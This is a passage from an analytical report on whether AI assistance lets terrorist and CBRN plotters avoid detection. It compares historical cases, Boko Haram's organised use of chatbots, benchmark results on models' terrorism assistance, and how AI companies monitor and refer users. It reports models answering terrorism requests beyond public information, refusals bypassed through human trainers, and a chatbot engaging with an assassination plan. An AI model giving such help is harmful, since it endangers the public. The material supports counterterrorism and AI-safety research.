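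AI would not have removed any of these clues. The sermons were leakage, the soil evidence came from production or testing, and the confinement and the abduction were crimes against people who had come into conflict with the cult. AI might have had an indirect effect by letting a smaller group do what Aum did. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, argue that a group needs a team with several kinds of expertise to produce a weapon from anthrax. If AI replaced some of those specialists, fewer people could talk, defect or attract attention.

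Investigators also responded slowly in Carus's smaller cases. In April 1993 Canadian customs officers searched the car of Thomas Lavy, an electrician driving from Alaska to Arkansas, and seized ricin powder that he reportedly told them was a deadly poison. American investigators took no serious interest until the spring of 1995, and arrested him that December. In Leahy's case, the seized material went unanalyzed for about three months. Since investigators were this slow when the poison had already been seized, they would probably have taken even longer to follow up a report of an odd question.

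Aum's work with germs went almost unnoticed. In the summer of 1993 members released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had only a harmless strain used in vaccines. Carus writes that the authorities learned of the cult's attempts to use biological agents only after it had collapsed and former members confessed. Much of what researchers now know also comes from the perpetrators. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* suggests that the germ programme had previously received little attention because so little information was available.

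The usual assumption that a completed attack reveals the plot behind it may not hold for biological weapons. People may mistake a biological attack for an ordinary outbreak, or not notice it at all if it makes nobody ill. After followers of the Rajneeshee sect contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984, the authorities took a year to get information linking the outbreak to the sect. Uncounted biological plots may therefore include some that were carried out.

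### Scientists who raised no alarm

Al-Qaeda's attempt to make an anthrax weapon is the best available test of whether expert contacts expose a plot, because its leaders looked for experts. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the organisation's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief after reading a book on such weapons. Pita and Gunaratna quote him as arguing that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He also listed scientific articles and books and suggested finding someone to obtain them.

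The specialist was Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani government microbiologist. He travelled in Europe in 1999 looking for a dangerous strain, vaccines and equipment, and used his membership of a scientific society to gain access, according to *U.S. stymied in al-Qaeda anthrax case*. In letters to al-Zawahiri, he claimed to have visited a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain. He failed to get the strain or the vaccines, and al-Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and attitude, dropped him in 2000.

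The people Rauf dealt with should have been able to spot him, but there is no public sign that any of them reported him. A security service might have received a report and never disclosed it. The plot came to light because coalition forces found his letters in Afghanistan in late 2001. Pakistan's intelligence service arrested him that December and released him in 2003 for lack of evidence. An American commission later concluded that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been further advanced than intelligence agencies had thought, which suggests that his contacts in Europe had not given them a good early warning.

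Rauf's hosts were understandably not alarmed, because he had a doctorate and a plausible reason to be interested in anthrax. Tobias's question is odd because he is a layman. The people who can ask scientists the most useful questions are often those whose questions seem least strange. Several of the culprits in Carus's survey were scientists or doctors themselves and had less need to ask anyone.

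Private AI help would have replaced only part of what Rauf was doing. It could have explained articles to him and perhaps spared him a conference, but it could not have given him a strain, a vaccine or a laboratory, which he mostly failed to get. None of his contacts is known to have led to a report, so the authorities would have lost no documented lead if AI had replaced some of them. Scientists and laboratories may have become warier since 2001, so the same visits might worry someone today.

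His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in science. Sufaat worked on the programme in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001. He then tried to restart it in Indonesia by approaching a man in the microbiology division of a research institute. The man refused to cooperate, even though he was a relative of Hambali, a senior figure in Sufaat's network.

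Pita and Gunaratna do not say whether the microbiologist who refused to help Sufaat told anyone. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001, but he had also let two of the September 11 hijackers use his apartment and taken part in a church-bombing plot, so they had ample reason to arrest him without a tip from the microbiologist. The refusal still mattered because it left Sufaat without a collaborator. A person can refuse to help even if he never calls the police, and an AI system that answers every question removes that obstacle too. However, that effect belongs under the usual heading of technical help rather than detection.

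### Whether an inquiry alone has exposed a plot

None of the cases examined here came to light solely because someone asked an expert a technical question or looked for information in a library. Al-Zawahiri's reading list comes closest to a library inquiry. Coalition forces in Afghanistan later found several books and journal articles on biological weapons, but no librarian or bookseller is known to have raised the alarm. Leahy, Lavy and Ray Mettetal had printed books about poisons, and Carus does not describe a bookseller or librarian reporting any of them. Security guards caught Mettetal, a neurologist who made ricin, in a clumsy disguise near a former supervisor's parking space.

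Technical questions have turned up as evidence after an investigation had begun. In 1997 American tax officials seized the car of James Dalton Bell, a trained chemist, over unpaid taxes and found a document about rewarding the assassination of officials. They then searched his home and a friend's, and the investigation uncovered emails in which the friend had asked Bell to look into ricin. The question had not alerted the authorities when the friend asked it. If he had asked a private AI system instead, investigators would have had less evidence, but the seizure of the car would still have started the investigation.

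The closest thing to a counterexample is from 1945, and historians dispute it. A Jewish resistance group known as DIN planned to kill a vast number of Germans in revenge for the Holocaust by contaminating city water supplies. In one account that Carus summarises, the group had nobody who could grow germs, so its leader went to Palestine to enlist scientists. The leaders of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army there, learned of the plan and were horrified. They gave him false papers for his return to Europe, then reported him to the British as suspicious, and the British arrested him.

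If that account is right, a search for expertise did lead to exposure. But other historians say the group only ever sought chemical poisons, though Carus thinks the version with germs is more likely. The Haganah's leaders stopped the man after someone told them what he intended, and nobody had grown suspicious of an innocent-sounding question. He also needed the germs themselves, which no answer to a question could have supplied.

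Six cases and a few smaller ones are too few to show that such inquiries never expose plots. If a worried scientist reported an inquiry and the person gave up after a quiet visit from the police, the case might never be written up. The known cases are probably also biased towards late discovery, because prosecutors and researchers can substantiate a chemical or biological plot much more easily when they have a powder or vial to test. Carus's survey does include people who only expressed an interest in biological agents, but evidence of interest is harder to find and confirm.

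There might also be few such cases because plotters are afraid to ask. Someone who expects a lecturer to call the police may never write to her, and a plot prevented this way would not appear in a list of arrests. Private AI help would remove that restraint. But the cases offer little evidence that fear held plotters back. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist was the "safest" course, though he may have been referring to the danger of handling germs. Most of the others had books, directions or training, so they did not need to write to a lecturer.

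The following table applies the test to the six main cases and to DIN.

| Case | What gave the plot away | Stage at that point | Would private AI help have removed the clue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 1995 | Telephone call about an order, which the supplier's employee reported | Acquiring materials | No |
| Aldawsari, 2011 | Chemical order, which the supplier and the freight company reported | Acquiring materials | No |
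| Minnesota Patriots Council, 1991–1992 | Talk of attacks, which an informant reported, then ricin that a member's wife took to the authorities | Materials in hand, then weapon produced | No |
| Cologne, 2018 | Purchases that a foreign intelligence service noticed, and a public tip about radicalisation | Acquiring materials or later | Probably not |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995 | Statements about sarin, which lawyers reported, then traces in soil, but police acted too late | Production or later | No |
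| Rauf, 1999–2001 | Letters found in Afghanistan, with no known report from the experts he met | After his search for materials had failed | No |
| DIN, 1945 (disputed) | Search for scientists' help, after which the Haganah had the leader arrested | Acquiring materials and expertise | Perhaps in part |

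## Which contacts AI can replace

Most of the plotters in the chemical and biological cases already had instructions or training. A plotter with neither may have to approach someone, and whether AI can replace that person depends on what the plotter wanted from them. Either a lecturer or an accomplice can explain how a device works, but only the accomplice will help build it.

### The contacts one by one

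An expert can explain a principle and suggest why an attempt failed, and AI systems are now good at both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, finds that models are rapidly overtaking the scores of human experts. But a model cannot easily pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from having done the work. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a Hudson Institute paper on Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke write that the group's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A lecturer who answers a letter can't pass on that kind of skill either, so AI could replace her almost completely. She would then have no chance to notice the plot, although none of the case histories contains a plot that came to light through a technical question alone.

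Librarians help people find books and articles. AI can do this too, but so can search engines. If a plotter would otherwise have used a search engine, using AI instead doesn't remove a person who might have noticed the plot.

On an online forum, a plotter can get answers from several people, and some company. AI can supply the answers. A plotter who asks AI instead is not seen by the forum's other members, its moderators, or any undercover officers or researchers who are watching. But these observers would notice little about someone who only reads the forum, so AI hides only the plotter who would have posted. AI may also give plotters something new to post about. Broekaert and Clarke searched the channels of Islamic State's main chat server and found supporters discussing which chatbots could help with explosives and cyberattacks. Researchers could see these supporters because they had gone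 to other people for advice about AI.

A remote mentor is an experienced member of a terrorist group who coaches a recruit over the internet. Researchers call Islamic State's mentors "virtual planners", and Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of their work. Like a mentor, a chatbot can answer questions at every stage and encourage the recruit. Hadley, who heads the internet monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, argues in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that even a model that withholds instructions may settle a user's doubts or make him feel that someone takes his project seriously. But a chatbot cannot introduce the recruit to other members or send him the group's money.

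Using AI in place of a mentor could hurt detection more than using it in place of a lecturer. An agency watching the mentor, or an undercover officer posing as one, is looking for plots and knows how to respond to them. A lecturer who receives an odd letter has to decide whether to report it to the police.

Some people also treat a chatbot as a confidant. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) puts their exchange at roughly five thousand messages. Nobody knows whether Chail would otherwise have told a friend, but if so, the chatbot replaced a disclosure that might have led to a tip. That possibility matters because talk and threats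 have exposed far more plots than technical questions have, but people who confide in a chatbot can still confide in friends or family.

A skilled accomplice brings knowledge, and often labour, money and nerve. AI can replace him only if the plotter mainly lacked knowledge. In that case, the plot could become much harder to detect, because every accomplice has relatives and careless habits that might expose it. TorchStone Global's *Anatomy of a Foiled Plot* describes a Californian group, the Turtle Island Liberation Front, whose members called for violent revolution on public Instagram accounts. The posts quickly attracted law enforcement's attention, and the FBI sent in a paid informant. A chatbot would probably not have helped the members stay hidden, since they had come together over a shared cause and were advertising it.

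Some suppliers have a technical desk that answers customers' questions about a product. AI can answer many of the same questions, and when a customer asks AI instead, the desk's staff have no chance to notice an odd question. The supplier still receives an order, with a payment and a delivery address, and Aldawsari was detected because of an order.

### Fewer people, quieter research and less time

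Asking a chatbot reduces the number of people who could report Tobias only if he would otherwise have written to someone like the lecturer. If he would have searched the web instead, AI may still make his research harder to detect, because he might no longer visit an extremist website that an intelligence agency is watching. The foreign service in the Cologne case may have noticed Sief Allah H. this way. But a long conversation with a hosted model may reveal Tobias's purpose more clearly than a list of searches would.

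AI could also shorten the early stages. If each month of preparation carries a 5 percent chance that someone notices, a plotter who needs a year has a 46 percent chance of exposure, and one who needs six months has a 26 percent chance. Saving time would lower the risk even for people who would otherwise have used only a search engine, because it doesn't depend on avoiding any particular person. But AI help does not guarantee a short plot. Varga describes a sixteen-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used ChatGPT over six months of preparation before stabbing three classmates. Constant access to help might even keep someone going who would otherwise have given up, and every extra month gives relatives and neighbours another chance to notice.

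### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence of AI use inside a terrorist organisation comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. Juelich studied Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, including the faction Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

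The former members said both main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other leading systems. They described using AI to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. A fighter might once have gone to the group's own specialists for this help.

The factions kept their specialists, however, and put some of them in charge of the AI. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that former commanders told Juelich of dedicated teams of five to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* adds that the teams included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or the AI team, who sent back the answers. A single technical question could therefore go through several people.

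AI also brought outsiders into the camps. HSToday describes training sessions that foreign jihadists held there from 2023, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. When a model refused a request, trained users could ask the outside trainers for help. A refusal then led to a conversation with another person, much as it might send Tobias back to the lecturer.

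In Boko Haram, AI seems to have added contacts, along with payments and journeys that someone might notice. But the group is a poor guide to people like Tobias. It has camps and fights an open war that has killed about 43,000 people, and its survival doesn't depend on whether a neighbour calls the police. A lone plotter has no AI team to staff and probably nobody to train him.

A former fighter told Juelich in an interview, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." His remark may apply more widely. If he is right, a plotter with AI help might need fewer tests, and neighbours would hear fewer explosions.

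The study depends on what former members remembered and were willing to tell. According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Press accounts disagree about when she did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with ADF Magazine's statement that the interviewees were last involved in 2024. Most of the AI use she documented dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

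### What plotters have used AI for

Individual plotters are closer to Tobias's situation. Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker contains more than 30 cases in which plotters used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the attacks were linked to more than 70 deaths. ICCT's count is lower and covers only Europe and North America. Neither count shows what the plotters would have done without AI, and AI did not necessarily cause the deaths in the linked attacks.

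In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) sort the uses of AI in their database of that year's plots into three kinds. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives, to create images of their planned attack, and to refine their tactics through personal, step-by-step guidance. Most of the learning could have come from a web search, and the images probably didn't replace help from another person. Personal guidance might otherwise have come from a mentor or a forum member, because a search engine doesn't provide it. Broekaert and Webber note that extremists had long relied on forums, social media and messaging apps for this sort of help.

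The following table applies the same question to six cases from 2025. CSIS describes the Delhi case, Broekaert and Clarke describe the Vienna case, and Varga describes the other four. The last column is a judgement, because none of these sources reports whom the plotter would otherwise have asked.

| Case | Reported use of AI | What AI probably replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle bombing | A Special Forces soldier used ChatGPT before the attack | Web searches |
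| Palm Springs clinic bombing | Research on explosives and detonation | Web searches, or possibly a forum or mentor |
| Pirkkala school stabbing | Planning over six months | Web searches, or possibly a confidant |
| Tira knife attack, Israel | Questions about attack methods | Web searches |
| Vienna arrest, with no imminent plot | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | Web searches, or possibly a forum or confidant |
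| Delhi bombing | Learning to make a rocket, with YouTube as another source | Web searches and videos, or possibly a mentor |

None of the six cases includes a known person whom the plotter would have approached without AI and who would have gone to the police. The two knife attackers needed little technical advice, and the same is true of many plotters. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) found that lone actors or small groups were behind most of the terrorist attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025, and ASIS International notes that they used simple methods. People planning such attacks have few technical contacts for AI to replace.

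Still, investigators record what a plotter did, so a letter he never sent won't appear in the case file. Varga found that existing counterterrorism monitoring had missed the AI use in nearly every case he examined, although OpenAI's systems had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. His finding is good evidence that AI conversations are hard for the authorities to see. It doesn't show that AI made these plots harder to detect, because the authorities would also have missed most web searches a teenager made at home.

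### Whether AI does more than a search engine

In the first run of its benchmark for comparing AI models, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Around a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models fully refused 57 percent of requests overall and about 80 percent of those about explosives. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests in a group of topics that included operational security, so they may also give advice on secrecy.

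The team had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded the difference between that and the models' answers. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information.

This result matters for detection because a plotter may have to ask another person for what a search engine cannot provide. Someone who would have got stuck after a web search, and then written to a lecturer or joined a forum, might now be able to carry on alone. But a model needed only one such answer to be counted among the 15, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen. Also, many people who get stuck give up without asking anyone. Better answers from AI would make these people more capable without changing their contact with others.

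The benchmark covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the team had listed, and it allowed one question with no follow-up. Hadley therefore treats the results as a lower bound. The lack of follow-up matters a good deal here because a mentor is useful mainly for what he says after the first answer hasn't worked. Of the 27 models tested, 23 were open-weight, including two with their safeguards deliberately removed, so the averages may not reflect the systems that most plotters use.

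### How much AI changes terrorism

Several researchers think the threat from terrorist use of AI is easy to exaggerate. The Combating Terrorism Center's May 2026 article finds that AI has made terrorists' existing activities more efficient, but finds little evidence that it gives them new capabilities. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian at CSIS expect effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the more likely ones only moderately so. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described adoption as relatively slow.

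Much of this is compatible with the argument about detection, which assumes that AI adds nothing to a plotter's skill. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves expect AI to let individuals and smaller groups do tasks that used to take more people. That would mean fewer people knew about the plot, even if a sceptic can fairly call it efficiency.

The sceptics' stronger objection is about what AI replaces. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, terrorists have been able to research targets from their laptops for many years, and AI mostly helps them make better use of information that was already online. If so, AI mostly replaces search engines, not people. The article adds that using AI carries security risks for them, because it may give the authorities advance warning or leave them evidence.

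Hadley accepts nearly all of the article's reasoning about which technologies terrorists choose, but uses it to dispute the article's conclusion. Terrorists like tools that are cheap, available and simple. An open-weight model without safeguards fits that description, he argues, and no company can see what its user asks. ChatGPT keeps appearing in the known cases, which sceptics can cite as evidence that plotters choose convenience over privacy. But those cases are a biased sample, since a plotter who leaves conversations on a company's servers is more likely to become a known case. Hadley concedes that the largest open-weight models are too big for an individual to run at home, and Broekaert and Clarke note that locally run models are often much less capable than the leading commercial ones.

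Newer evidence weakens the sceptics' view that jihadists are not adopting AI. The Combating Terrorism Center article cites an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and thought that they had no operational need for it. The article also mentions poor internet access in countries such as Chad, where only 13 percent of people were online in 2025. Two months later, Juelich reported organised AI use by a jihadist group in the Lake Chad region. Researchers who rely on public sources had evidently missed it, and could be missing quieter users elsewhere. The sceptics' best reply is that even heavy use may have little effect. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot's advice won't fix. That would limit the number of extra attacks even if AI hid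 more plotters.

Broekaert and Clarke, who are on the sceptical side, also raise the idea that AI could make plots harder to detect. Jacob Shapiro argued in *The Terrorists' Dilemma* that terrorists have to communicate to plan, but each communication gives the authorities another chance to find them. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots could ease this problem, provided that supporters find private ones that work well and adopt them widely. How much chatbots help would depend on the purpose of the messages. A recruit could ask a chatbot for technical advice instead of a mentor, but members of a cell would still have to talk to each other to agree on a date, share out money or decide whether to trust a newcomer.

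Broekaert and Clarke also warn against taking comfort from terrorists' slow adoption of AI. Terrorists adopted the internet gradually too, starting with static websites, and now depend on it for much of their recruitment.

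## What happened when plotters moved online

Before chatbots, the internet gave plotters much of what they had once got from libraries, printed manuals and local mentors. They could read in private and get help from strangers, and officials worried that this would make them harder to detect. Mosaic's *The Myth of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2016) quotes the researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who recalls that counterterrorism officials used to look for the places where jihadists met, tapping phones and checking video for signs of a cell. Once recruits could find each other and plan attacks online, there was often no meeting place to watch. AI now raises the same worry, so it matters whether police caught fewer of the plotters who went online.

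### Attack numbers

Benson (2014), in *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism*, found that internet access had spread worldwide without a matching rise in completed cross-border terrorist attacks. The internet offers terrorists anonymity, information and cheap communication, but Benson argues that states gain at least as much from it, partly because online activity leaves traces that investigators can follow. Bailey (2014), in *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism*, describes Benson's list of al-Qaeda attacks from 1995 to 2011, in which casualties fell steeply after the attacks of 1998 and 2001. Benson attributes this mostly to the group's loss of its safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, and online instruction did not make up for the lost training.

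This is weak evidence about detection. Western governments greatly expanded counterterrorism after 2001, which could have masked an advantage the internet gave plotters. Benson's figures also leave out domestic plots like Tobias's. But his warning about method applies directly to AI. Analysts who start from an attack and work backwards will usually find that the attacker used the internet, because nearly everyone does. As more people use chatbots, lists of plots involving AI will grow even if AI makes no difference.

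The effect may also change over time. *Communications Technology and Terrorism*, which uses data on 199 countries from 1970 to 2014, finds the most terrorism at intermediate levels of communications technology, which here includes newspapers and television. The proposed explanation is that this technology helps terrorists recruit and coordinate but also helps governments monitor and arrest them, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first. This country-level pattern can't show how police found any particular plot, but it is a reason not to treat the first few years of AI use as typical.

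### Online learning and face-to-face contact

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) covers 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorism since 1990 or who had died carrying out an attack in the United Kingdom. Of these, 54 percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their plans, and the figure was 76 percent from 2012 onward. One in ten had used online resources to overcome an obstacle in planning an attack, which is probably the closest parallel to asking a chatbot for help when something goes wrong.

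Plotters who learned online had more than four times the odds of having dealt in person with others in their network, compared with those who didn't. If the internet had simply replaced face-to-face contact, their odds should have been lower. One likely reason is that committed plotters do more both online and in person. Another is that the researchers had to treat any behaviour their sources didn't mention as absent, so well-documented plotters would seem more active in both settings. The internet may therefore have replaced some contacts for some people, even though the overall figures don't show it.

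Gill and colleagues' results show that lone plotters were more likely than members of a cell to learn online, although the paper's summary lists cell members as the likelier group. The results fit the idea that plotters use technology when they have no accomplices to ask. But the study can't show whether learning online helped them avoid detection, because its sample leaves out plots that nobody noticed and plots that the authorities disrupted without a conviction.

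### Whether police caught more of the online plotters

START's *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018) covers 479 extremists from 2005 to 2016, about half of whom were involved in domestic terrorist plots. Of those who used social media to plan, finance or carry out an attack, 10 percent succeeded. The success rate was 34 percent among people who used it only in ways START calls passive, such as reading, sharing material and discussing ideology, and 36 percent among those who did not use it at all.

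Reading extremist material online therefore made little apparent difference, while seeking practical help from other people was associated with failure. This comparison partly supports the argument about AI. If a chatbot replaced the help that active users sought from other people, their success rate might rise towards that of the passive users, from two in 20 to about seven in 20. This estimate is generous because people who plan attacks on social media are probably careless in other ways too. The group is also so small that two more successes would have doubled its success rate.

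People trying to join foreign wars show a similar but weaker pattern. Of the 40 who dealt with an online travel facilitator, or someone they believed was one, 30 percent reached a conflict zone, compared with 47 percent of the 76 who had no such contact.

*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) examined 231 people, including attackers, would-be travellers and those who helped them. A plot counted as successful if the attack went ahead or the traveller reached Islamic State territory. The odds of success were 81 percent lower for people who had learned or planned online than for the rest. Combined with the totals for the whole sample, this implies success rates of about 33 percent for the online group and 72 percent for the rest. Their arrest rates were about 86 percent and 65 percent, respectively. People who had been in contact with fellow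 supporters online also succeeded less often, and security services were much more likely to have known about them already.

These studies do not show that heavier internet users were caught more often than lighter ones. Whittaker compared people who had some recorded online activity with people who had none, while START distinguished between kinds of use. Gill and colleagues tried to find out how many hours plotters spent online but usually could not.

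Whittaker's results may also overstate how risky it was for plotters to go online. Court files were the best source on what people did online, and many of those who reached Islamic State territory had no court file. If nobody recorded a traveller's internet use, the coders counted it as absent, which would make those who got there look less active online than they were. Police can also search a suspect's accounts after something else has drawn their attention to him. The studies are fair evidence that going online did not give plotters a large advantage, but they do not prove that it made them easier to catch.

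Moving online may also have left less time for anyone to notice. According to START, in 2005 the average American foreign fighter took about 18 months to go from first encountering extremist beliefs to taking part in an extremist act. In 2016 it took 13 months.

### How the internet created new observers

Plotters who asked for help online often found an undercover officer. In *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, Mueller and Stewart (2015) reviewed 61 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States after September 2001. In 11 of them, someone used chat rooms, Facebook or Twitter to look for like-minded people or possible partners. Mueller and Stewart write that these people usually "simply got connected to the FBI".

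Others gave themselves away without asking for anything. Heather Coffman, who tried to help an accomplice travel to Syria, had a Facebook profile picture supporting armed jihadists. Someone alerted the FBI, which sent in an undercover agent. Using a chatbot would not have hidden her, just as it would not have hidden the Turtle Island Liberation Front.

The case of Najibullah Zazi gives the argument about AI much more support. Zazi and two others planned to bomb the New York transit system in 2009. He had trained in Pakistan but still could not get the bomb to work, so he contacted someone overseas several times, more urgently each time. Intelligence agencies had long been watching the address he used. Unlike the chemical and biological plots, this one produced a technical question that reached the authorities, and a private AI system able to answer it could have made those messages unnecessary.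 But the question put Zazi at risk mainly because of whom he asked, since any message to that address might have attracted attention.

Remote handlers, who coached recruits by message, created the same weakness on a larger scale. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, found that such handlers had communicated with the plotters in at least eight of 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. One handler could coach many recruits. Rachid Kassim, who ran a channel on the messaging app Telegram, is thought to have orchestrated more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. An agency that gets access to such a handler can find many plotters, who may not know about each other.

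Usaamah Rahim, in Massachusetts, came under surveillance partly because of his contact with the handler Junaid Hussain. Another handler, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, introduced Mohamed Jalloh to a man in the United States so that the two could plan an attack. Al-Sudani did not realise that the man was an FBI informant. A chatbot could not have made that introduction. Recruits also wanted the authority of Islamic State. One New York supporter asked Hussain whether it was permissible for a friend to die in an attack on the police, and a chatbot's permission would presumably have counted for less.

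These new observers produced a huge number of false alarms. Mueller and Stewart, who are sceptical of mass surveillance, cite reports that the FBI followed up more than 5,000 leads a day, and estimate that at most one in 10,000 pointed to anything real. They also report that of 5,000 suspicious phone numbers passed on by the NSA, only ten seemed worth asking a court for permission to investigate further. A lecturer who gets one alarming letter in her career may give the police a more useful warning than a system that flags thousands of people a day, even though the system monitors far more.

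### What encryption had already hidden

Many plotters were using encrypted messages before chatbots were available. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company that carries the messages, from reading it. About 20 percent of the people in Whittaker's study had used it, and using it had no significant relationship with whether they succeeded.

Whittaker notes that undercover agents entered encrypted conversations because supporters invited them. Encryption hides messages from outsiders, but not from the person the plotter is writing to. The finding is far from conclusive, because it rests on fewer than 50 users and the study could have missed a moderate benefit from encryption. Other online activity was associated with failure, but encryption was not, which Whittaker sees as a possible sign that encryption was a safer way to communicate.

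Switching to AI therefore conceals less for someone who would otherwise have used an encrypted chat than for someone who would have posted on a public forum, because the chat company already couldn't read the messages. Using AI does remove the other person from the conversation, and in several of these cases that person was working for the police.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| Source of help | Other people in the conversation | Who else may see it |
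|---|---|---|
| Online manual | None | The website's owner, or an agency watching the site |
| Public forum | Members, moderators and possibly undercover officers | The platform and anyone who visits |
| Encrypted chat with a handler | The handler, who may be under surveillance or an informant | Usually nobody, unless police get access to a device |
| Hosted AI model | None | The AI company, if it reviews conversations |
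| Open-weight model on the user's machine | None | Usually nobody, unless police get access to the device |

Plotters who moved online were exposed mostly by the people they met there and the records that companies kept. A plotter who uses a hosted model instead leaves only the company's records, and one who runs an open-weight model at home avoids both kinds of exposure. Police could adapt to forums by joining them, which they cannot do with a user's conversation with a model.

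An even more important difference is that online information could not answer a plotter's questions. Benson argues that a plotter often needs an instructor as well as instructions, just as many people cannot cook well from an online recipe. In Mueller and Stewart's cases, the Boston Marathon bombers were the only plotters who built a successful bomb with information from the internet. Others who got stuck had to give up or ask someone, as Zazi did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that a human mentor can answer follow-up questions but may expose the plot, whereas AI can adapt its advice without involving anyone else. The internet may have done little to hide plotters because it left them needing other people. If AI meets that need, the reassuring findings about the internet will not apply to it.

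The precedent remains useful for hosted models because online records did help investigators. But a record prevents an attack only if somebody reads it in time and acts. Bailey describes a parliamentary report on the 2013 murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby. The report found that one of the killers had told an extremist in a Facebook chat that he wanted to kill a soldier. Whether AI companies would notice such a message and act in time depends on how they monitor conversations.

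An open-weight model on a home computer is more like a downloaded manual than a forum. START found that passive users of social media succeeded about as often as non-users, which gives no sign that reading in private exposed people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that freely available manuals did not lead to a surge in sophisticated attacks, because the later stages were still hard. But a model can also answer questions, and there is no good precedent for a patient instructor whom nobody can watch or recruit as an informant.

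Whittaker also warns that removing terrorist material from large platforms may push people towards places investigators can't see as easily. Researchers estimated that Islamic State supporters had at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in late 2014, but could readily find fewer than 3,000 about a year later. Some supporters disliked the move to Telegram because they could no longer reach the general public there. Strict monitoring of hosted models could likewise drive plotters to open-weight ones. A plotter who only wants technical help would not lose an audience by switching, though he might get worse answers.

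## What AI companies can see and report

When Tobias puts a question to a hosted model, the company running it receives everything he types, usually together with an email address, and can keep it longer than a lecturer would keep a letter. But this record helps detect a plot only if someone at the company reads it, understands it and calls the police. Facebook held the message in which one of Lee Rigby's killers said he wanted to kill a soldier, but did not report it before the murder.

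### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, handles such cases. The process has five steps, and a plotter can escape notice at each of them.

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of a particular kind of misuse, along with lists of blocked terms and AI models that reason about the content. Some of it looks for patterns across a long conversation or several conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may look different beside the others.
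2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer look.
3. If the user broke the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. Most cases of violence end here, with nobody outside the company any the wiser.
4. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, sometimes with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI makes a referral when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".
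5. The police have to find the person, judge the danger and decide what to do.

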